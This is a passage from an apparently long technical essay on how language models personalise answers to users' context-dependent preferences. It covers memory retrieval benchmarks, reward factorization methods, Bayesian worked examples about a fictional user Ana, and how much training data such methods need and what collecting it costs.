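Long histories create the opposite problem, where the model overlooks the preference. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RealPref, a benchmark with 100 simulated users and histories of 2,000 to 247,000 tokens. Models followed preferences less well as the histories grew longer and as users expressed their preferences less directly. At the same total length, they also did worse when more irrelevant conversation came between the preference and the question. So a model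 may largely overlook a preference that Ana mentioned months ago and give too much weight to one from last week.

### Asking when there is no history

*PREFDISCO* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) has models question simulated users before answering, because a new user has no conversation history. For each user and problem, a language model selects the attributes that matter, such as empathy or technical detail, and gives each a preferred value and a weight. The simulated user answers questions truthfully but does not volunteer information.

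In 61 of 210 combinations of model and task (29%), the answer written after questioning the user suited them less well than a generic answer. The models asked only about 1.5 questions on average, although they had five turns, and those that asked more tended to do better. Simply asking Ana what she wants therefore does not always help, because a badly chosen question can lead a model to change parts of an answer that were already fine.

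Li, Bose and colleagues illustrate their approach with a user named Alice, who wants technical language when she asks a medical question for an exam and plain language when she asks the same question in an emergency. Her preference reverses as Ana's does, but the setting is hidden. However, they say their tests don't address preferences that conflict between contexts.

Even the choice of relevant attributes is uncertain. Three people checked 20 scenarios, each with ten supposedly relevant attributes and ten irrelevant ones. The reported accuracy against their majority vote was 61.5%, while random guessing would give about 50%. If people can't agree on what matters for a request, a model's score depends partly on whose judgment the benchmark uses.

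### Finding the relevant past session

A history of several months may be too long to give to a model in full, so many memory systems first search it for useful passages. Searching would be easy in CUPID because each request names its context, so a search for "Chen" would probably find most of the right sessions.

Ana doesn't label her conversations, and searches usually rank past text by how close its meaning is to the new request. Suppose she writes that her boss has stopped speaking to her. The closest match may be a factual question she once asked about employment law, but the conversation about her sister is a better guide to how long a reply she wants, because it has the same personal setting despite being on a different topic.

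*LUCid* (2026) measures this weakness with histories in which the useful session may differ from the request in wording or topic. On the hard cases, the best system found a relevant session among its top five results only about 3% of the time. That system organised the history into structured notes but still searched them by similarity.

A search can rank passages by how much they would improve the answer rather than by similarity. *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences* (2026) reports that this approach reached 75.7% accuracy on one benchmark, compared with 55.7% for the strongest similarity-based method. The advantage was smaller on a benchmark where users often stated their preferences explicitly, because searching by topic already worked well there.

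Memory systems sometimes fail to pass a user's preferences to the model. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) distinguishes preferences about content from preferences about how an assistant should interact with the user. In tests of three retrieval-based memory systems, assistants selected the right interaction preference about 50% of the time, no better than with no memory. The systems retrieved what the user had done and with whom, but rarely how the user had asked to be treated. File-based memory did somewhat better, though assistants still applied preferences from one context to others.

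Better retrieval alone wouldn't solve PairPref. Because the request and the stored preference are identical in both situations, a search based only on the request returns the same memory each time, and the model still has to decide whether to use it.

### What simulated users can and cannot show

Researchers know the right answer in a simulated history, as they did with the synthetic users in the earlier experiments. They can also vary one thing at a time, as Kim and colleagues did when they removed the irrelevant sessions. This makes simulations useful for exposing failures and locating their causes.

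Simulated histories are much worse for predicting how often those failures will happen to real people, and estimates based on them could be too high or too low. CUPID's simulated users name the context in every request, assign one preference to each context, and keep giving feedback until the answer is perfect. Real users leave things out, have several concerns at once, and often accept a mediocre answer or give up, all of which would make their preferences harder to infer.

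Kim and colleagues chose preferences that common sense would not suggest. For example, one user wants procedures split into numbered micro-steps, with a check after each major section. Many real preferences are easier to guess. Even without a history, a model could suspect that someone who has just fallen out with her sister doesn't want a long reply.

These histories also do not show that people have contrasting preferences, because a language model was instructed to write the contrasts. One third of the cases in CUPID are contrastive by design, and the proportion in ordinary use could be very different.

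### People judging answers based on their own memories

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) brings in real users. Participants ran a prompt in their own ChatGPT accounts to extract a profile, their preferences and 100 recent queries, then added events from the past month. For each query, the researchers retrieved nine memories and had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 write one answer with them and one without. They kept the 15 pairs per person in which the memories made the most substantial difference. After quality checks, 821 judgments from 87 people remained:

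| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

If the judgments were split evenly among the three instructions, the difference between the first two columns would have a standard error of about 5.5 points. On that assumption, only the last row shows a clear preference, which is against memory. The selection of pairs matters here too, because people didn't judge the many queries where memory changed little.

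Automated judges chose the personalised answers much more often than people did. Among the 291 pairs where participants had a strong preference, people chose the answer with memory 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 and 81% for an existing reward model. Training an assistant with either judge as the reward would push it towards the overuse of memory seen in PairPref.

The researchers therefore trained their own reward model. It scores each pair of answers on 12 features, such as length and whether an answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the person. It weights these features the same way for everyone, and predicts 72.8% of the strong preferences of people it wasn't trained on. As with PRISM and Community Alignment, much of the accuracy researchers have achieved comes from a good shared model.

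Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, which gives a measure of consistency that the earlier experiments lacked. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, or 74% when their first preference was strong. The paper describes its model's 72.8% as approaching the 74% figure, but by the same calculation as for the earlier annotators, 74% agreement would let a perfect model predict about 85% of choices. This estimate rests on only 46 comparisons, but it suggests that a model could still predict these preferences better.

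The researchers retrieved the memories and generated the answers themselves in an offline study, so they didn't measure the effect of ChatGPT's own memory feature. They also didn't compare each person's preferences across settings. A company with a deployed assistant could do both by occasionally showing users two answers, one written with memory and one without, and recording each choice along with the kind of request.

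## What the training data must cover

For reward factorization to capture Ana's preferences, records that pair each choice with the kind of request would have to meet two requirements. The shared functions must be able to learn from the training users' choices that a preference for length can reverse between factual and personal questions. Ana's own choices must then show that hers does. A data set can meet one requirement well and fail the other completely.

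### What the training users must show

If every training prompt is factual, the training loss does not depend on how the basis functions score answers to personal questions. The network still scores those answers, but the scores are whatever carries over from the factual prompts.

Adding personal prompts doesn't help if everyone in the training data resembles Ben, who likes long answers to everything, or Cho, who likes short ones. A single function that rewards length under every prompt fits all their choices, with a positive weight for Ben and a negative one for Cho. No weight on that function will suit Ana, however many comparisons she answers.

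Training can also fail, less obviously, when the data include all four patterns of taste but each person judges answers in only one setting. For example, half the people might judge factual answers and half personal ones, with some in each half favouring long answers and others short ones. The same single function fits these data as well as any larger basis could, because nobody's choices link the two settings. Some training users therefore have to judge answers in both. If tastes in a third setting depend on the combination of tastes in the other two, some users have to judge answers in all three.

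People like Ana may also be too rare to influence the basis. Suppose one training user in a hundred shares her pattern, with reward gaps of 2 and as many personal choices as factual ones. A function that captures the reversal would raise accuracy on that person's choices from 50% to 88%, but overall accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. A developer who picks the number of functions by validation accuracy, as Bose and colleagues do, could easily miss a gain that small. Recruiting more people like Ana would help, but the training data would then overrepresent them.

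It also helps if several people judge the same pair of responses. If only one person judges a pair and picks the short answer about a quarrel, the long one may just have been clumsy, but a difference in quality can't explain why ten people disagree about the same pair. In the version of PRISM that Shenfeld and colleagues used, nearly all of the 50 judgments per prompt came from simulated users, so the basis was learned mostly from a language model's simulation of how people disagree.

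### What Ana's own choices must show

Once the basis is fixed, the system looks for the weights w that make Ana's choices most probable. The log-likelihood is

ℓ(w) = Σ log σ(w · d_i)

where σ is the logistic function and d_i is the difference between the basis scores of the chosen and rejected responses in her i-th comparison. Take the two functions (1, 0) and (0, 1), which reward length under factual and personal prompts respectively. If she picks a factual answer that is one unit longer, d_i is (1, 0) and w · d_i is just w_1. The personal weight, w_2, drops out. Two thousand factual comparisons would leave the likelihood exactly as flat in w_2 as none at all.

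Any guess about w_2 must then come from other people. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × P(her choices if she is like Ben) / P(her choices if she is like Ana)

Ben and Ana answer every factual comparison alike, so the likelihood ratio for those comparisons is 1. If 90% of the people who like long factual answers are like Ben and 10% are like Ana, the odds stay at 9 to 1 for Ben after any number of factual choices. The system therefore treats Ana like Ben and gives her a four-paragraph answer about her sister. Factual choices would be enough to predict the other preference only if the two preferences always went together in the population.

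Personal comparisons are far more informative. With a reward gap of 2 in either direction, someone like Ben picks the short answer with probability 0.119 and someone like Ana with probability 0.881. Each short answer she picks therefore multiplies the odds for Ben by 0.119/0.881, or 0.135:

| Short answers chosen in a row | Odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 1 for Ben |
| 1 | 1.2 to 1 for Ben |
| 2 | 6 to 1 for Ana |
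| 3 | 45 to 1 for Ana |

Ana will sometimes pick the long answer by chance, which moves the odds back. Even so, a few personal comparisons are usually enough:

| Personal comparisons | People like Ana whom the system gets right | People like Ben whom it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 78% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 93% | 99.4% |

A single personal comparison doesn't help here, because Ben stays ahead whichever answer she picks. But sixteen factual comparisons and four personal ones would serve her much better than twenty factual ones, so it matters how the comparisons are spread across settings as well as how many there are.

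Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) present *FSPO*, a method for training language models to personalise from a few choices. They note that N choices between two responses can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user, so nine comparisons could in principle distinguish 512. But if all nine are factual, they cannot distinguish Ana from Ben.

### What a system assumes when it has no evidence

The 9-to-1 odds depend on the system knowing how common each kind of user is, and some methods don't use that information. Suppose Ana has answered only factual comparisons and always picked the long answer.

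LoRe fits a new user's weights to that user's choices alone. The weights must be non-negative and sum to one, so the functions (1, 1), (−2, 1) and (1, −2) could serve all four users. The first and third give the same gap for factual answers, so Ana's choices can't distinguish them. If the search starts from equal weights, it will drop the second function and split the weight evenly between the other two. Her gap for personal answers is then ½ × 1 + ½ × (−2) = −½, a mild preference for short ones. This is right for Ana by chance, but the system would assign the same preference to Ben, and people like Ben outnumber people like Ana nine to one.

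Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights, which in the simple basis of (1, 0) and (0, 1) pulls the personal weight to zero. Their system would therefore treat Ana as indifferent to the length of personal answers. Eldagla and colleagues instead penalise departures from the population's weights, so in the same basis their model would predict that Ana wants a long answer, as most people do. This is the most sensible default of the three, although it is wrong for Ana.

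*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* presents variational reward factorization (VRF), which trains a network on many users, so the network can learn that people who like long factual answers usually like long personal ones. VRF represents each person and each basis function as a bell curve, and gives more weight to the basis functions whose curves are closest to the person's.

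Storing a probability distribution over Ana's taste instead of a single estimate could let the system represent more certainty about her taste in one setting than in another. The precision of the estimate (one divided by its variance) is the sum of the precisions of the individual comparisons. Suppose one dimension represents her taste in personal answers. If the network gives each factual comparison a variance of 100 in that dimension, twenty of them leave a variance of 5. One personal comparison with a variance of 1 would then reduce it to 0.83. However, the network has to learn to assign these variances, and no term in the training loss directly targets them.

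VRF also calculates how much the basis functions differ on a pair of responses. Suppose it puts 0.9 of Ana's weight on a function that suits Ben and 0.1 on one that suits her. For a factual pair, both functions give a gap of 2, so the variance is zero. For a personal pair, the gaps are 2 and −2, with a weighted mean of 1.6 and a variance of 1.44. During training, VRF divides the mean by √(1 + π × variance / 8), which here lowers it to about 1.28 and makes the model's prediction less confident. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which response scores higher, so this adjustment alone wouldn't get Ana a shorter answer. But a chatbot could use the variance to decide when to ask her what she prefers.

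### How many comparisons help

A few comparisons per user can be enough to predict most new choices when the users are simulated. With nine comparisons each, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3% of new choices by the most diverse PersonalLLM users, one percentage point less than for users who had supplied 45. These users were near-copies of ten reward models, so the task was mainly to identify which of the ten each user matched.

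Bose and colleagues also found that LoRe's accuracy for new users rose steadily as the number of comparisons increased on PersonalLLM, Reddit TL;DR and PRISM, while two rival methods barely improved. The formatting fault that casts doubt on LoRe's published accuracies also casts doubt on these results, especially the one for PRISM.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their system, PReF, on simulated users who each had two fixed traits, such as preferring concise or formal answers. PReF scored 77% after 5 comparisons, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. These figures are described in one part of the paper as win rates and in another as a measure of ranking accuracy. Singh and colleagues found a similarly small gain from extra choices in a review-writing task. For the types of user in the training data, the win rate over an unpersonalised model rose from 78.4% with four choices to 80.4% with eight.

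Eldagla and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with real people from Community Alignment. They trained their model on 140 people, froze the basis and the shared weights, and fitted only the personal part for 60 new people. Averaged over three runs, the accuracies in per cent were:

| Comparisons per new person | Shared weights only | With personal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
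| 5 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

With few comparisons, the personal weights probably hurt performance slightly by fitting noise. The original reward model scored 63.8%, so the shared weights had learned something that generalised to new users.

Gaps in the new people's own comparisons are unlikely to explain this table. Their comparisons and test pairs both came from their ordinary conversations, so a setting that was common in one was probably common in the other. We would see the same results if the basis lacked the right functions, or if the new people had few stable tastes of their own. In either case, collecting another fifty comparisons from each new person would be a poor use of their time.

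### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Shenfeld and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by asking about whatever their system knows least. For a pair whose basis scores differ by d, the uncertainty is proportional to

√(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), where H = Σ p_i (1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ + βI

The sum runs over the comparisons the user has answered, p_i is the predicted probability of each choice, β is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix. Each answered comparison adds to H in the direction of its d_i, which lowers the uncertainty about similar pairs.

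Suppose Ana has answered twenty factual comparisons with a gap of 2. Each one adds 0.881 × 0.119, or 0.105, to the factual entry of H. If β is 0.1, for illustration, that entry is 2.2 and the personal entry is still 0.1. The uncertainty is 0.67 for another factual pair and 3.16 for a personal one, which correctly reflects the lack of personal comparisons in the data.

PReF can't always find the most informative comparison, because in each round it samples a prompt before it looks for the two most informative responses. If the prompt is about the sea, a reward function that responds only to personal prompts gives every answer the same score, so comparing answers provides no information about that function. PReF would need to choose the prompt with the same formula it uses to choose the responses, which would be a simple change.

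In simulations, 15 comparisons chosen this way did as well as more than 40 chosen at random. Shenfeld and colleagues also had 28 volunteers each judge 30 pairs. The system learned each volunteer's weights from the first 15 pairs and tried to personalise GPT-4o's answers in the rest. The volunteers preferred the personalised answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

The basis in that study came from the simulated users with two fixed traits. None was designed to prefer long answers in one setting and short ones in another, so the training data included no deliberate example of a reversal. A volunteer like Ana could have answered 15 perfectly chosen comparisons and still received a compromise. No volunteer received answers personalised for another, so some of the 67% may reflect changes that most people would have liked.

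### Synthetic users with more varied tastes

If people like Ana are rare or hard to recruit, developers could create synthetic users like her. Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic preferences and fine-tuned a small language model to answer each request after reading a few of the user's earlier choices. The training users have to be varied enough that a new person resembles some of them, and consistent enough that a few of their choices predict the rest.

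The team had a language model list several viewpoints on each question and write an answer from each to get varied responses. They also repeatedly revised the user descriptions to make each user's preferences consistent. If a description didn't settle which of two responses its user would prefer, GPT-4o picked one at random and added a sentence that would justify the same choice in future. This reduced the labels' uncertainty from 0.64 nats to 0.13, compared with 0.69 for a coin toss.

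The revision could easily remove the pattern that Ana needs. Singh and colleagues' example of inconsistency is a user who prefers vegan recipes for a cake but steakhouses for a date, though a real person might well have both tastes. In their illustration, one question about a marketing career leads to "prefers hands-on experiences" being added to a woman's description, which then applies to everything she asks. The team also regenerated data when users disagreed with each other too much. A consistent user can still have a reversal if the description includes it, for example "wants detail about science and brevity about family". Developers who want the basis to learn reversals should deliberately write such descriptions and cover all the combinations.

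One of the three tasks comes close to this. Its 550 users want explanations suited to their education, and a user's expertise can differ between fields. A doctoral student in computer science might want a technical account of sorting algorithms and a plain one of cell division. The specially trained model's answers beat unpersonalised ones 91.8% of the time, compared with 81.4% for a model that read the same choices without the special training. Singh and colleagues don't report results by field, so the model may have learned each user's average expertise rather than how it differs between fields.

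In a study with 50 real people and 11 questions, participants preferred the personalised answers to the base model's 68% of the time. Synthetic training data can therefore help with real users, at least for the everyday recommendations in this study. It is not yet known whether a preference reversal learned from invented people would transfer as well.

### Splitting the data to test coverage

A test can overstate coverage if it is too similar to the training data. Eldagla and colleagues avoided this in their synthetic experiment by holding out whole prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues went further and tested on new people and new prompts together, after estimating those people's weights from prompts in the training set.

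For real conversations, Eldagla and colleagues held out individual turns, so a message about a quarrel could be in the test set while the next message in the same conversation was in the training set. This should have made personalisation easier, so it doesn't weaken their negative result. But a team that reports a gain from personalisation should hold out whole conversations.

None of these splits holds out a setting. Doing so would separate the basis's need for data from the new user's:

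| Settings used to train the basis | Settings in Ana's own comparisons | What accuracy on her new personal prompts measures |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and personal | Factual and personal | Whether the method works when the data cover both settings |
| Factual and personal | Factual only | How well other people's tastes predict hers |
| Factual only | Factual and personal | Whether her choices can rescue a basis that never saw personal prompts |
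| Factual only | Factual only | Whether a taste carries over to a new setting unaided |

An overall average can hide a failure in one setting or for one group of users. Researchers should therefore report each setting separately, but even this isn't enough in the table's second row, where a model that treats everyone as Ben is right about personal answers for nine people in ten but always wrong for Ana.

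Researchers don't know in advance which real people are like Ana. They could use half of each person's personal comparisons to sort people by apparent taste, and test the model on the other half. If they used the same comparisons for both, they would count chance choices as tastes.

The gap in length between long and short answers also needs to be similar across settings. If long factual answers are four times the length of short ones, but long personal answers are only slightly longer than short ones, personal choices will provide less evidence about length preferences, and the model will look worse on them for that reason alone. Topic should vary independently of setting, so the data should include factual questions about families, such as "How do relationships between siblings change with age?", and personal questions about science, such as "Should I give up my chemistry course?" Otherwise,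 a model could pass by using words like "sister" to identify personal questions.

A check on whether people prefer longer answers should likewise look at each setting separately, because opposite preferences can cancel in the overall count.

### The price of covering many settings

The number of comparisons required grows quickly because the basis may need a function for every combination of setting and attribute, and each function adds a weight to estimate. At four comparisons per setting, ten settings would take 40 comparisons for length alone.

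In *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) paid 960 people $1.80 each for sessions of about seven and a half minutes. Each session had 10 or 20 comparisons and three final judgments, so one judgment took roughly 25 seconds and cost about 10 cents. At that rate, 40 comparisons would take 17 minutes and cost $4. Collecting them from a thousand training users would cost a company about $4,000, although long answers would take longer to read than the food suggestions and pictures in this study. But few new users would spend 17 minutes choosing between answers before getting any benefit.

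A chatbot could instead wait until a setting comes up. It would show Ana two answers the first few times she asks something personal. That way, it would never ask about settings she doesn't use. Recording the setting explicitly would reduce the data needed to train a router, as MiCRo's few hundred context-labelled examples suggest, but it wouldn't reveal what Ana in particular wants.

Pădurean and colleagues avoid the coverage problem by asking the user about the current request. Their system writes 20 answers, shows the user a series of pairs, and uses the choices to find the best answer. When participants followed their own tastes on questions about food, the selected answer beat the default one 79% of the time after five comparisons and 86% after ten. An answer picked at random from the 20 beat the default 44% of the time. Because the user makes every comparison within the current setting,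 the method could work even when that setting is hidden.

Pădurean and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the user has to start again with every question. The system also assumes that each choice is free of error, to narrow the options quickly. With a reward gap of 2, a user would make five choices without an error only 53% of the time. Five comparisons may be worthwhile for planning a dinner, but a person who has just fallen out with her sister is unlikely to want them, and it would be kinder to ask her one plain question about what she needs.

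The simplest alternative is to use the shared reward by default and depart from it only in settings where the user's own choices contradict it. If that reward is prompt-conditioned, it already reflects what most people want in each setting, and in the test with 60 new people it did at least as well as personal weights. In the worked example, Ana would get long personal answers until she had twice picked a short one.
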